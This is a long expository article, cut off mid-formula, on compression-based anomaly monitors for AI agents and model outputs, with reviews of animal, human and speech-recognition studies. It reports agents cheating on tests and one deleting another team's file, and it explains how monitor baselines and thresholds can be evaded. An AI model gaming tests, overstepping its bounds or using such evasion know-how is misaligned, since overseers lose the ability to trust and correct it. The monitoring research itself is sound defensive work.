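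In the other test, a script copied large amounts of data from a web server. Its traffic was at a distance of 19.05 from the baseline, compared with 0.91 for ordinary traffic. When the researchers added 1.3 megabytes of harmless downloads to the baseline, the script's distance fell to 0.79, slightly less than the 0.84 for ordinary traffic. An agent's baseline carries the same risk. If it includes legitimate bulk deletions, an improper one may look normal, and if the agent was already gaming its tests when the company recorded the baseline, gaming counts as normal.

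A compressor can do a similar job without an explicit probability model. Wang, Han and Fang (2011), in *Anomaly Sequences Detection from Logs Based on Compression*, explain the idea with gzip. Four normal sequences, 1234 1235 1234 1235, compress to 30 bytes when joined. Adding another 1234 leaves the size at 30 bytes, adding 1237 makes it 31, and adding 32145 makes it 35. The last sequence counts as the strangest because it adds the most bytes.

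They consider gzip itself a poor choice for logs. It has limited memory, works on bytes instead of log entries, and finds false patterns where sequences meet. Their method replaces repeated strings of log entries with short rules and scores a new sequence by how many symbols it adds to the set of rules.

The method was tested on two web programs with intermittent faults. For the first, it was trained on 500 correct requests and then checked 1,000 others, two of which had timed out. Those two scored 41, and the next highest score was 3. For the second, three of 1,003 requests were faulty. All three scored 27, and no other request scored above 1.

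Agents are unlikely to give such a clean separation. A web server runs nearly the same code for every request, so its 3.3 million training entries shrank to 2,793 symbols. Two good runs by the same agent, however, can differ greatly. The method also reports a fixed number of top-scoring sequences instead of using a threshold. This keeps the amount of review constant, but somebody has to read the reports even when nothing is wrong.

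### When low surprise is suspicious

Siboni and Cohen's botnet detector flags only sequences with a low probability. They argue that an attacker can't evade it by repeating one legitimate sequence, because 001001001… does not look like the output of a fair coin. But a fair coin produces that sequence with the same probability as any other of its length, so a threshold on probability can't catch it.

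Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, describe a measure without this gap. They treat an observation as anomalous when it is more compressible than is usual for the process that produced it, and they define its anomaly score as

$$\delta(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x \mid P)$$

Here P is the probability under normal behaviour, and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, given a description of P. One example is a set of sensors that all report the same idle value after a transmission fault.

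The same reasoning applies to an agent in Deng's data that keeps repeating step E. This repetition is less surprising than normal behaviour. A hundred such steps carry about 55 bits of surprise, but "E, 100 times" takes only a few bits to describe, so δ is large. Disordered behaviour can also have a large δ, because its surprise under P rises more than the length of its shortest description. A score from an LZ78 tree therefore needs two thresholds, as the phrase count does.

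Subtracting the trace's own complexity also helps detect routines that are unfamiliar but more rigid, which average surprise can miss. In a long trace, average surprise is roughly the entropy rate of the new behaviour plus a penalty for differing from the baseline. When an agent adopts such a routine, the penalty rises while the entropy rate falls, so the total may not change.

In practice, an LZ78 code length can take the place of K. Sreedharan and Sharma (2013), in *Nonparametric Decentralized Sequential Detection via Universal Source Coding*, do this in a test for radio channels and sensor networks. They know what the signal looks like when nothing is happening, but not what a change would look like. After n symbols, their test computes

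$$W_n = -\log_2 P_0(x) - L(x) - \frac{n\lambda}{2}$$

where $P_0$ is the normal distribution of the data, L is the length of the data's LZ78 code in bits, and λ is the smallest difference worth detecting, in bits per symbol. While nothing has changed, the first two terms roughly cancel and W drifts down by λ/2 per symbol. After a large enough change, it drifts up at least as fast. The test stops when W crosses an upper threshold, which means a change, or a lower one, which means normal.

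At small n, the LZ78 code is too long because the method is still learning the patterns, and this pushes W down and hides changes. Sreedharan and Sharma therefore add a correction of $n\varepsilon_n$, with

$$\varepsilon_n = C\left(\frac{1+\log\log n}{\log n} + \frac{\log\log n}{n}\right)$$

The constant C depends on the alphabet size. With base-2 logarithms, the bracket is 0.59 at 100 symbols, 0.44 at 1,000 and still 0.27 at a million, so the correction matters for any realistic agent trace.

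Even with the correction, the test performed poorly on some simulated data. The average of its false-alarm and miss rates never fell below 30 per cent in one comparison or 10 per cent in another. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, a rival based on simple symbol counts, did much better in both, although in the first it needed an extra constant to get below 23 per cent. On a third kind of data the two were about equal. The researchers attribute the difference to learning speed. Ignoring constants, the excess code length per symbol shrinks like 1/log n for LZ78 and like (log n)/n for the estimator. At 1,000 symbols, the estimator's excess is a tenth of LZ78's.

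The simulated symbols were independent, which suits a memoryless estimator. An agent's actions depend on its earlier ones, so a small Markov model with the same kind of smoothing is a fairer comparison for agents. It is likely to learn faster than an LZ78 tree when normal traces are scarce.

### A monitor built for AI agents

The most relevant test of cumulative sums on agents is in Dubey (2026), *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, which does not use Lempel-Ziv complexity. Dubey monitored agents through easily computed measurements of each step's text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details of the action such as its type, duration and any error. The data comprise 2,823 runs. In most of the tests, Dubey deliberately introduced the failures, which included loops, chains of tool errors, drift away from the goal and corrupted tool results.

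The detector is an echo-state network, a neural network whose connections are random and fixed except in the last layer, which is trained. It learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's measurements, and its prediction error serves as the surprise. Each of the three groups of measurements has its own cumulative sum, and the alarm uses the largest. Dubey sets the threshold at the level that only 5 per cent of healthy validation runs reach, so the false-alarm limit applies to each run as a whole, regardless of its length.

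Dubey compared this detector with ten others, including the Mahalanobis distance (how far a step lies from the normal average, allowing for correlations), rolling entropy, a linear predictor and several conventional neural networks. None of them counted phrases. In simulations, most of the detector's advantage came from keeping a separate sum for each group of measurements, and a conventional network given the same sums outperformed it. A phrase count might therefore be more useful as one of several sums than as the only one.

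The abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that the detector caught 71 per cent of failures at a 5 per cent false-alarm budget. The body of the paper says this figure comes from simulated measurements, with no language model involved. On real agents doing a long research task, at a matched false-alarm budget, the detector caught 57 per cent of failures for a Qwen model and 38 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another research group, it caught 4.8 per cent, no better than flagging runs at random.

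Much of the difference depends on how long a run continues after the failure begins. The echo-state network caught 9 percentage points more failures than the Mahalanobis distance when a run had at most three steps left, and 40 points more when it had at least nine. In AFTraj-2K, 61 per cent of the failed runs ended within three steps of the failure starting. A cumulative sum can't grow much in that time, and a phrase count over long windows would have even less data to use.

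Loops were among the easiest failures to catch, with detection rates between 48 and 100 per cent across the real datasets that contained them. Every detector based on how surprising each single step was missed slow drift away from the goal.

The study also supports keeping a separate baseline for each model. Dubey calibrated the detector on a Qwen model and then used it on a Llama model with the same tasks and tools. The detector gave false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs and ranked failures above healthy runs only 53 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. After Dubey recalibrated it on runs from the Llama model, it ranked failures above healthy runs 89 per cent of the time.

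On one set of tasks, simple checks did better than the monitor. One program recomputed the agent's reported total from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96 per cent of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54 per cent and flagged 11 of the healthy runs. But such checks require tasks with a known structure, and a screen would be most useful on tasks for which nobody can write them.

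### How many alarms would be right

An alarm's usefulness also depends on how common bad runs are. We can illustrate this by applying the headline figures, 71 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, to 10,000 runs.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives a realistic range for the share of bad runs. It reports how often agents built on 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 test scenarios. The lowest rate was 0.8 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest as 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0 per cent.

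| Share of bad runs | Bad runs | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80 | 57 | 496 | 10% |
| 8.0% | 800 | 568 | 460 | 55% |
| 62.8% | 6,280 | 4,459 | 186 | 96% |

The same monitor's alarms are wrong nine times out of ten for one agent and almost always right for another. An alarm multiplies the existing odds that a run is bad by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 14 here. At the real-agent detection rates of 57 and 38 per cent, the factor would be about 11 and 8, respectively. On AFTraj-2K it would be about 1, so an alarm would carry almost no information.

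The 71 per cent was measured on failures, not cheating. Loops and tool errors disrupt a run, but an agent that games a test may go through its usual steps, so the detection rate for cheating could be far lower. Gray Swan's rates also come from test scenarios and may not match how often the same models cheat in everyday use. According to Faisal, these rates include cases in which an agent oversteps its bounds, such as one that freed up space by deleting a file another team was using.

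A company will rarely know its own rate of cheating in advance. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites one audit that found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark, and another that found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. Its own audit of 22 models found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful runs.

When bad runs are rare, a second check can remove many of the false alarms before a person sees them. Dubey tested a language model as a judge and found that it caught 55 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of healthy runs. If its mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's, it would flag 31 of the 57 bad runs in the table's first row and 26 of the 496 false alarms. More than half of the remaining alarms would then be correct, but the two checks together would miss 49 of the 80 bad runs.

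## What the measure has shown in animals and people

None of the detectors Dubey compared counted phrases. But behavioural scientists have used phrase counts and related measures on mice, rats and people, often in experiments that controlled how predictable the behaviour was.

### Making behaviour less predictable

In *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020) rewarded mice for complexity itself. Each mouse moved between three marked spots, A, B and C, and was rewarded with electrical pulses to the brain's reward pathway. It could not get two rewards in a row at the same spot, so every move was a choice between the other two. During training every spot gave a reward, and the mice settled into running in circles, A B C A B C, with an occasional turn back.

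The researchers then changed the rule. At each move, a program took the mouse's last nine choices, added each of the two options in turn, and compared the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the two strings of ten. Only the option that gave the higher complexity earned a reward, but if the two tied, either one did. The options tie in half of all possible situations, so choosing at random earns a reward 75 per cent of the time. Circling earns nothing, and a mouse that memorised the right sequences could reach 100 per cent.

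(The program can't have used the 1976 count exactly as described earlier. If an unfinished phrase counts, the tenth symbol never changes the total, and every pair of options would tie. Leaving out unfinished phrases would produce the differences that the task needs.)

The experiment had 27 mice and ten sessions under the new rule. Each session lasted five minutes and contained at most 200 choices. The success rate rose over the first five sessions and then levelled off near 75 per cent. The complexity of whole sessions, normalised with random surrogates, also rose and then levelled off.

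A success rate near 75 per cent suggests random choice, but a mouse that had partly learned the rule could also reach it. Belkaid and colleagues therefore fitted a learning model that could remember up to nine earlier locations. With the full memory, the simulated mouse learned which options were rewarded. The model fitted the real mice best with a memory of three locations, though only slightly better than with shorter memories, and with choices that became more random over the sessions. Each turn the mice made depended on the previous turn but not on the one before that, and a reward on one move had no detectable effect on the next.

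The mice were not perfectly random, however. They turned back on about 30 per cent of moves, whereas a fair coin would give 50 per cent. Independent choices with that bias have an entropy rate of 0.88 bits per move instead of 1, which helps explain why the mice's average complexity stayed below that of the surrogates.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave every choice a 75 per cent chance of reward, and the mice went on choosing as before. Other mice, which went straight from training to this rule, mostly kept running in circles. The two groups had the same task and the same chance of reward, but the complexity of their choices differed because of what they had learned earlier. Such differences are a risk for anyone setting a baseline.

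Peng, Genewein and Braun (2014), in *Assessing randomness and complexity in human motion trajectories*, compared Lempel-Ziv complexity with other measures. Ten people moved a cursor through a grid of 100 cells, and each move became one of four symbols: up, down, left or right. They drew repeating patterns of their own, copied random letters one on top of another, or tried to move randomly. In a later pursuit game, they had to evade a program that predicted their next move. In each condition, each person completed 50 trials of 200 moves, which the researchers joined into one sequence of 10,000 symbols.

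Lempel-Ziv complexity put the conditions in the expected order. Patterns were the most regular, followed by letters, random movement and the pursuit game. Even in the game, people were more regular than a computer-generated random walk. Three other kinds of measure gave the same order:

- how often a program predicted the next move correctly
- how far the sequence could be compressed
- approximate entropy, which reflects how often short stretches that match go on matching for one more symbol

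Lempel-Ziv complexity and the prediction program showed significant differences between all six pairs of conditions. Neither compressor separated copied letters from random movement, and approximate entropy did not separate patterns from letters. This gives some support to counting phrases instead of measuring the size of compressed files.

The order also stayed the same when Peng and colleagues varied the grid cell size, but the values changed. Smaller cells made each step easier to predict but raised the raw phrase count, because the cursor crossed more of them.

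Playing against an opponent had a similar effect in a study by Wong, Merholz and Maoz (2021), *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments*. Students tried to produce random sequences of rock, paper and scissors, then played 200 rounds against a program that exploited their habits. On a score based on LZ78, their choices during the game were statistically indistinguishable from a computer's pseudo-random ones. The improvement disappeared when they returned to producing sequences without an opponent. Telling students they had to be random to win did not help them further.

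Before this comparison, Wong and colleagues removed 12 of 111 students because at least one of their sequences had an unusually high or low score. If most of these unusual scores were low, the exclusions made the remaining students look more random as a group.

### Complexity and skill

Peng and colleagues also calculated a fifth measure, effective measure complexity, which put the human conditions in nearly the opposite order. It is the total amount by which knowledge of the past reduces apparent randomness:

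$$E = \sum_{L=0}^{\infty}(h_L - h)$$

Here $h_L$ is the uncertainty about the next symbol when the previous L symbols are known, and h is the entropy rate. For a fair coin, past symbols never help predict the next one, so every term is zero. Every term is also zero for a constant sequence, because the next symbol is never uncertain. A strictly alternating sequence has 1 bit of uncertainty before any symbol is known and none after one symbol, so E is 1 bit.

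People's own patterns had the highest values, followed by copied letters and then both kinds of random movement, which did not differ significantly. Computer-generated sequences, both random and strictly repetitive, scored lower than any human movement. A single lower threshold might therefore catch both loops and disorder in an agent that normally follows a rich routine.

But it is hard to estimate. Even with 10,000 symbols per person, the researchers could only count histories of up to four moves, and they extended the results with a fitted curve. For the range of exponents they give, the sum has no finite limit, so its value depends on where the calculation stops.

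High complexity isn't a sign of success either. Reznikova, Levenets and colleagues (2019), in *Using the Data-Compression Method for Studying Hunting Behavior in Small Mammals*, filmed nine species hunting live cockroaches. They coded the animals' actions with 19 letters, such as W for a bite and R for handling the prey, and kept only the hunts that ended in a kill. An adult rat's hunt averaged about 22 letters, too few for a compressor, so the researchers combined randomly chosen hunts from each species into 300-byte files and compressed them with bzip2, which is not a Lempel-Ziv method but also exploits repetition.

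Adult Norway rats' files shrank to 55.3 per cent of their original size, and the other species' files to between 49.5 and 52.0 per cent. The difference was only 10 to 17 bytes per file, but it was statistically significant. The length of the hunts does not explain it, because Mongolian hamsters' hunts were about as long as rats' and their files shrank to 49.8 per cent. The mix of actions might explain it, because bzip2 uses shorter codes for common letters. The researchers did not rule this out by testing shuffled sequences.

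The compression score had little to do with hunting ability. About 70 per cent of hunts by narrow-headed voles failed, yet their successful hunts were about as compressible as those of a shrew that specialises in insects. Young rats bit and seized their prey more often per hunt than adults did, and a larger share of the young rats' actions were essential to the kill, but their compression score of 54.3 per cent was not significantly different from the adults'.

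*Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér, 2023) re-analyses an earlier experiment and shows rats winning with simple behaviour. A rat chose between a left and a right hole and earned a reward if a computer program had failed to predict its choice. The weakest program reacted only to strong biases in the rat's choices, a more sensitive version reacted to smaller biases, and the strongest used machine learning to combine many weak trends.

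Twelve rats faced each program. Against the weakest one, they typically varied their choices at first, then settled on simple patterns such as left, right, right after 100 to 300 trials. After "left, right" the program predicted another left, so the rat won by going right again. A rat that repeats this pattern produces only four phrases, L·R·RL·RRLRRL…, however long it continues. The complexity of its choices fell while its rewards stayed high. The switch to simple patterns came later against the more sensitive program, and against the strongest one the rats' choices continued to look random.

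Outwitting an opponent required high complexity only when the opponent was good at finding patterns. A fall in complexity may mean that an animal is stuck, or that it has found a weakness it can exploit repeatedly. Researchers can tell which from the record of rewards, but not from the phrase count.

### The block decomposition method

Zenil and colleagues mainly used the block decomposition method, which aims to measure complexity in strings too short for a compressor. It relies on the fact that a randomly chosen computer program is more likely to print a simple string than a complicated one. If m(s) is the probability that such a program prints the string s and then stops, the Kolmogorov complexity of s is approximately

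$$K(s) \approx -\log_2 m(s)$$

Researchers estimated these probabilities by running about 2.8 trillion small Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers, and recording how often each string appeared as output. A string that accounts for one output in 256 gets a complexity of 8 bits.

This works directly only for strings of up to about 12 symbols. For a longer sequence, the method cuts the sequence into blocks, looks up each block in the table of results, and adds

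$$C = \sum_p \left(K(p) + \log_2 n_p\right)$$

where p runs over the different blocks and $n_p$ is the number of times each one occurs. The logarithm makes repeats cheap. The block 101010 has a complexity of 8 bits, so four copies in a row cost 8 + 2 = 10 bits. Four different blocks of similar complexity would cost about 32.

Zenil and colleagues also tested the underlying table on ants. In an earlier experiment, scout ants found food in a maze and then passed on the route, a series of two to six left or right turns, to other ants. Here are the seven routes with six turns, where 0 is right and 1 is left:

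| Route | Time to pass it on | Complexity from the table | 1976 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000000 | 88 s | 5 bits | 2 |
| 111111 | 90 s | 5 bits | 2 |
| 101010 | 130 s | 8 bits | 3 |
| 010101 | 135 s | 8 bits | 3 |
| 010001 | 180 s | 8 bits | 4 |
| 101101 | 200 s | 8 bits | 4 |
| 001000 | 220 s | 7 bits | 3 |

Compression with bzip2 was useless here. It turned every route into a file of 37 to 39 bytes, and the two constant routes in the table produced the largest files. The complexity from the Turing machines did much better, correlating at 0.82 with the logarithm of the time across all fifteen routes.

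But the 1976 phrase count, which Zenil and colleagues did not include, does at least as well, with a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the number of turns alone. Fifteen routes are too few to rank the two methods, but they show that phrase counting can work on short strings even when a compressor fails.

The block decomposition method has drawbacks for agent traces. Its sum doesn't depend on the order of the blocks, so an agent that verified its work before doing it could get the same score as one that worked in the usual order. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* states that the method behaves like ordinary entropy when it loses accuracy. Large alphabets are another obstacle. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) points out that psychologists had shown such measures to be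 useful for two-symbol sequences but not for larger alphabets. An agent with 12 tools has nearly three million possible blocks of six actions.

### From groups to individuals

These experiments are good evidence that complexity differs between groups or conditions when the task is fixed and data is plentiful, but much weaker evidence that a single score can identify an individual at a given moment.

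Suppose normal and faulty agents differ by one standard deviation in their average score. With 30 agents in each group, the difference between the averages is almost four times its standard error, so a researcher would be confident that it is real. But the individual scores overlap heavily, and studying more agents would not reduce the overlap. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal agents catches only 26 per cent of faulty ones. Catching 80 per cent with the same rate of false alarms would require a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations between the averages.

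In the last session, the mice's average complexity was clearly below that of random sequences, with a p-value of about one in a billion. Yet 65.5 per cent of the individual sequences were indistinguishable from random surrogates. This doesn't prove that those mice were choosing randomly, since a sequence of at most 200 choices may be too short to reveal a modest bias.

Pooling trials hides how much the scores of single trials vary. Peng and colleagues joined 50 trials before counting phrases, and if trials vary independently, an average over 50 has only about a seventh of the scatter of a single trial. Their results therefore don't show that 200 moves are enough to tell whether somebody is moving randomly. Reznikova and colleagues had nine files, each containing about 13 hunts, for 42 adult rats, so their scores describe the species rather than any particular rat.

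*Variability, Regularity, and Complexity of Time Series Generated by Schizophrenic Patients* (Hornero, Abásolo and colleagues, 2006) classified individuals by the timing of their key presses. People with and without schizophrenia pressed a space bar as irregularly as they could, and the patients' timing was more regular. The researchers chose a threshold using ten patients and ten controls, then tested it on ten more of each. Lempel-Ziv complexity correctly classified eight of the patients and nine of the controls, while approximate entropy correctly classified nine of the patients but only six of the controls.

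This is the most encouraging result for a screen, because the threshold was fixed before the test. But the test was very small, and one false alarm among ten controls is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Everyone also did the same task, designed to bring out irregularity. A company can imitate this by regularly giving its agents a standard task, but their everyday work is much less uniform.

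An alarm on an agent has to detect a change from its own baseline, but Hornero and colleagues compared different people. The closest human example is a case study of one patient, *Communication patterns in a psychotherapy following traumatic brain injury* (Rapp, Cellucci and colleagues, 2011). The researchers used a 22-symbol alphabet to code what the patient and therapist said in three one-hour sessions, four months apart. The patient met the criteria for borderline personality disorder at the start of treatment but not at the end.

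The normalised complexity barely changed, at 0.765, 0.758 and 0.763. Rapp and colleagues give the same three values for a second measure, so one set may be a copying error, but they report no significant change in either measure. Complexity per minute rose, largely because the sequences grew from 317 to 549 and then 713 symbols, a change that counting the symbols in each session would have shown.

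## Repetition loops and garbled text in model outputs

Written output provides far more data for measuring Lempel-Ziv complexity than a list of actions does. A 400-word reply has more than 2,000 characters. A reader can also usually see at a glance whether the text has broken down.

Repetition loops lower the phrase count. If a model writes "thank you" three times or three hundred times in a row, the 1976 rule gives 11 phrases: nine for the first nine characters, one for a space followed by t, and one long copy of earlier text. Garbled text raises the count because little of it repeats earlier text. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, built 1,000 documents, each of 479 words drawn at random from a corpus. gzip compressed these less than documents written by people or language models. An alarm on text therefore needs both a lower and an upper threshold,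 as an alarm on actions does.

### Whisper's retry rule

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, already uses compression to flag possibly faulty transcripts. Radford and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, explain that Whisper transcribes long recordings in 30-second stretches. It starts each stretch at temperature 0, keeping the five most probable transcripts at each step. If gzip shrinks the result more than 2.4-fold, or if the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1 (a sign of low confidence), Whisper tries again, raising the temperature in steps of 0.2 up to 1.0.

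The threshold of 2.4 is well above the compression ratio of normal prose. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), human text shrank about 1.85-fold on average and machine text about 1.7-fold. A threshold this high also misses short loops. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Welcome to the New York City City of New York City of New York". It has 62 characters, and gzip must store about half of them in full before it has anything to copy, so the text shrinks by much less than 2.4-fold.

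It is unclear how much the retries helped. Radford and colleagues call them crucial for long recordings and say that each of their decoding rules reduced errors overall. Yet in their results, adding the retries to the five-candidate search did not change the word error rate on any of the seven datasets, and the average stayed at 10.6 per cent. They acknowledge that Whisper still got stuck in loops and sometimes wrote text unrelated to the audio.

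Unrelated text was the more common problem. Barański and colleagues ran Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, so any words it wrote were invented. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of company earnings calls in which people had marked the invented passages. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested recordings without voices, most of them chosen because Whisper had already failed on them. All three studies used Whisper large-v3.

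| Study | Recordings | Transcripts with invented text | Share of those with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 | 40.3% | 9.1% |
| Jasiński and colleagues | 3,611 | 23.8% | about 2% |
| Zolkepli | 4,421 | 99.9% | about 0.8% |

Even a perfect loop detector would therefore miss more than nine in ten of these invented outputs. Barański and colleagues found that the two most common, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", together made up 35 per cent of the total. Both phrases are fluent and too short to compress.

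Jasiński and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on Whisper's own warning signs: the compression ratio, the average log-probability and the estimated probability that nobody is speaking. Its F1 score, which combines the share of invented transcripts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 23.6 per cent. The rate of repeated five-word sequences ranked invented transcripts above normal ones 50.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A neural network trained on the internal states of Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text, ranked them higher 87.6 per cent of the time and had an F1 score of 65.5 per cent.

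Loops can still be worth catching because each one adds so many errors. One Malay version of Whisper had a word error rate of 60.7 per cent on real Malaysian speech. When Zolkepli left out the roughly 1 per cent of clips in which the model repeated a token six or more times in a row, the rate fell to 33.9 per cent.

Loops are also more common in some conditions. When Barański and colleagues added 30 seconds of noise before or after short speech recordings, they detected inventions in about 45 per cent of the transcripts, and more than three-quarters of those contained loops. (They counted only loops and phrases from a list of known inventions, which inflates the share of loops.)

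Whether errors are loops or garbled text also depends on the model. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) describes what speech recognisers added to their transcripts when 30 per cent of the audio was masked. Loops made up 86 per cent of the additions for a small version of Whisper, 35 per cent for Whisper large-v3 and under 4 per cent for Qwen3. They made up under 2 per cent for Wav2Vec2, which has no language model and mostly added garbled sounds. A loop alarm that works for the small Whisper would therefore miss nearly all of Wav2Vec2's additions.

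### The LZ penalty

Whisper checks a passage after writing it. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to make loops less likely while the model is writing.

Before each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The LZ penalty adjusts the scores according to how a version of the 1977 Lempel-Ziv compressor would encode each candidate. The compressor takes the last 32 tokens and looks for a match in the 512 before them. Suppose it finds a match of l tokens, d tokens back. The adjustment for a candidate, in bits, is then

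$$\Delta = \begin{cases}\log_2 k & \text{if it does not occur in the 512 tokens}\\ \log_2 \delta & \text{if it occurs } \delta \text{ tokens back but breaks the match}\\ \log_2\!\left(1+\dfrac{d-l-1}{ld}\right)-1 & \text{if it extends the match}\end{cases}$$

The first line is large because the compressor has to spell out an unfamiliar token in full. The last is zero or below because extending a copy costs almost nothing. The model adds 0.15Δ to the candidate's score, which multiplies its odds by $e^{0.15\Delta}$. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this gives:

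| Candidate token | Δ in bits | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Extends a 32-token copy | −1.0 | 0.86 |
| Last occurred 100 tokens back, breaks the copy | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Absent from the 512 tokens | 17.0 | 12.8 |

A completely new token gains a factor of about 15 over one that continues a long copy. Most of this gain comes from raising the alternatives, since the deduction for copying never exceeds one bit.

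The usual remedies penalize single tokens. A repetition penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared, however often. A frequency penalty subtracts more with each use, so in a long text it eventually suppresses common words and punctuation. It can also replace one loop with another. An earlier version of the paper shows QwQ-32B repeating "Non!" until the penalty becomes too large, then doing the same with "This!" and "Third!". Such a passage would still have a very low phrase count.

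Ginart and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and a smaller reasoning model on science and mathematics questions. They identified degenerate answers using a language model as a judge and a search for any string repeated at least 20 times. At low temperatures, up to about 4 per cent of answers were degenerate with the repetition penalty, and the rate was much higher with the frequency penalty. With the LZ penalty, the rate was effectively zero and the models' accuracy did not fall. Calculating the LZ penalty slowed QwQ-32B by 0.03 per cent.

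This is good evidence that Lempel-Ziv code lengths detect real loops in text. It is weaker evidence that they would work as an alarm, because a false alarm on normal text wastes somebody's time, while a penalty that slightly changes normal text does little harm. Using both could also cause the alarm to miss failures. If a model loops because it cannot solve a problem, the penalty removes the loop without helping the model solve the problem, and a later phrase count would look normal.

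### Loops that change their wording

Reasoning models often repeat themselves with small variations. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model adds 6,270 and 3,737 by two methods, gets two different answers, and keeps asking why. It writes "But when I added step-by-step, I got 9997", and 46 paragraphs later "But when I did the step-by-step addition, I got 9997". A search for exact repeats would miss this. A Lempel-Ziv phrase count would partly catch it, because the parsing can copy the shared pieces from earlier text, but would miss a model that asked the same question in entirely new words.

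Xie and colleagues measured repetition in models' reasoning by splitting the text at blank lines and using a second model to compare the meaning of the pieces. They counted a piece as useless if its similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.99 out of 1. On graduate-level science questions, useless pieces made up at least 55 per cent of the tokens from three small DeepSeek models at temperature 0. The models rarely escaped a loop once it had begun.

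Comparing every piece with all earlier ones is too slow for live use, so the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the model's hidden states at each blank line. Hidden states are the internal numbers from which the model predicts the next token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier agreed with labels derived from the similarity rule about 90 to 94 per cent of the time at temperature 0, and 78 to 94 per cent at temperature 0.6. These figures do not measure agreement with human judgement.

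The chopper cuts the text after two long useless pieces in a row, or five short ones, and prompts the model to focus on the core problem. On the science questions at temperature 0, this shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by 54 per cent, while accuracy fell from 45.0 to 42.4 per cent. At temperature 0.6, the answers were 14 per cent shorter and accuracy was unchanged. Some answers fell back into a loop after the cut.

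Detectors that use hidden states have outperformed or complemented measures of surface repetition in both speech recognition and reasoning, but they require access to the model's internals and a new classifier for each model. A company that buys access to a model through an online service usually sees only the text it produces. Xie and colleagues did not compare their classifier with a compressor, so the size of its advantage over a Lempel-Ziv phrase count is unknown.

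### Two service faults

Sudden garbling is rarer than looping, but two companies have documented it in large services. Neither reported using a complexity measure, so the estimates below of what an alarm could have done are inferences.

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began sending some users nonsense. Replies switched between English and Spanish or strung real words together without meaning, and one answer about jazz records kept repeating "Happy listening!". In its incident report, OpenAI attributed the fault to an optimisation that made the model pick slightly wrong tokens on certain hardware. The company announced an investigation that afternoon, said within minutes that it had identified the issue, and declared the service normal the next morning. It did not publish what time the fault began, so the exact detection delay is unknown.

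The worst of these replies would probably have triggered an alarm with two thresholds. The wordy nonsense resembles the random documents of Hadad and colleagues, but it kept more of the grammar and so would have stood out less. The repeated phrase would have lowered the count. ChatGPT has so much traffic that enough bad replies to reveal a change would have arrived quickly, but users also noticed quickly, so the alarm might have saved hours at most.

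The second fault was subtler and lasted longer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a misconfiguration, introduced on 25 August, that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply in English might contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. It said its evaluations had missed the decline in quality, partly because its model, Claude, often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

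A complexity alarm would probably have missed the Thai greeting as well. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, the compressed size of machine text varied by about 4 per cent of its original size, which is 80 bytes for a 2,000-byte reply. The 18-byte greeting would add at most about 20 bytes to the compressed file, a quarter of that normal scatter. If one reply in 100 contained such a word, the average compressed size would rise by 0.2 bytes. Detecting that rise at three standard errors would take about 1.4 million replies, and a slight change in what users were asking could hide it.

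A check for characters from the wrong alphabet would catch a single Thai word. Anthropic said it had added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Running code is a better test for errors than compressing it.

### Comparing one message with another

Some breakdowns appear only when a message is set beside its neighbours. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model talk with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for 85 to 200 turns. After 30 normal turns, they inserted contradictions, changes of topic or irrelevant remarks at fixed intervals. They monitored the conversation with a quantity they call bi-predictability:

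$$P = \frac{I(S, A; S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

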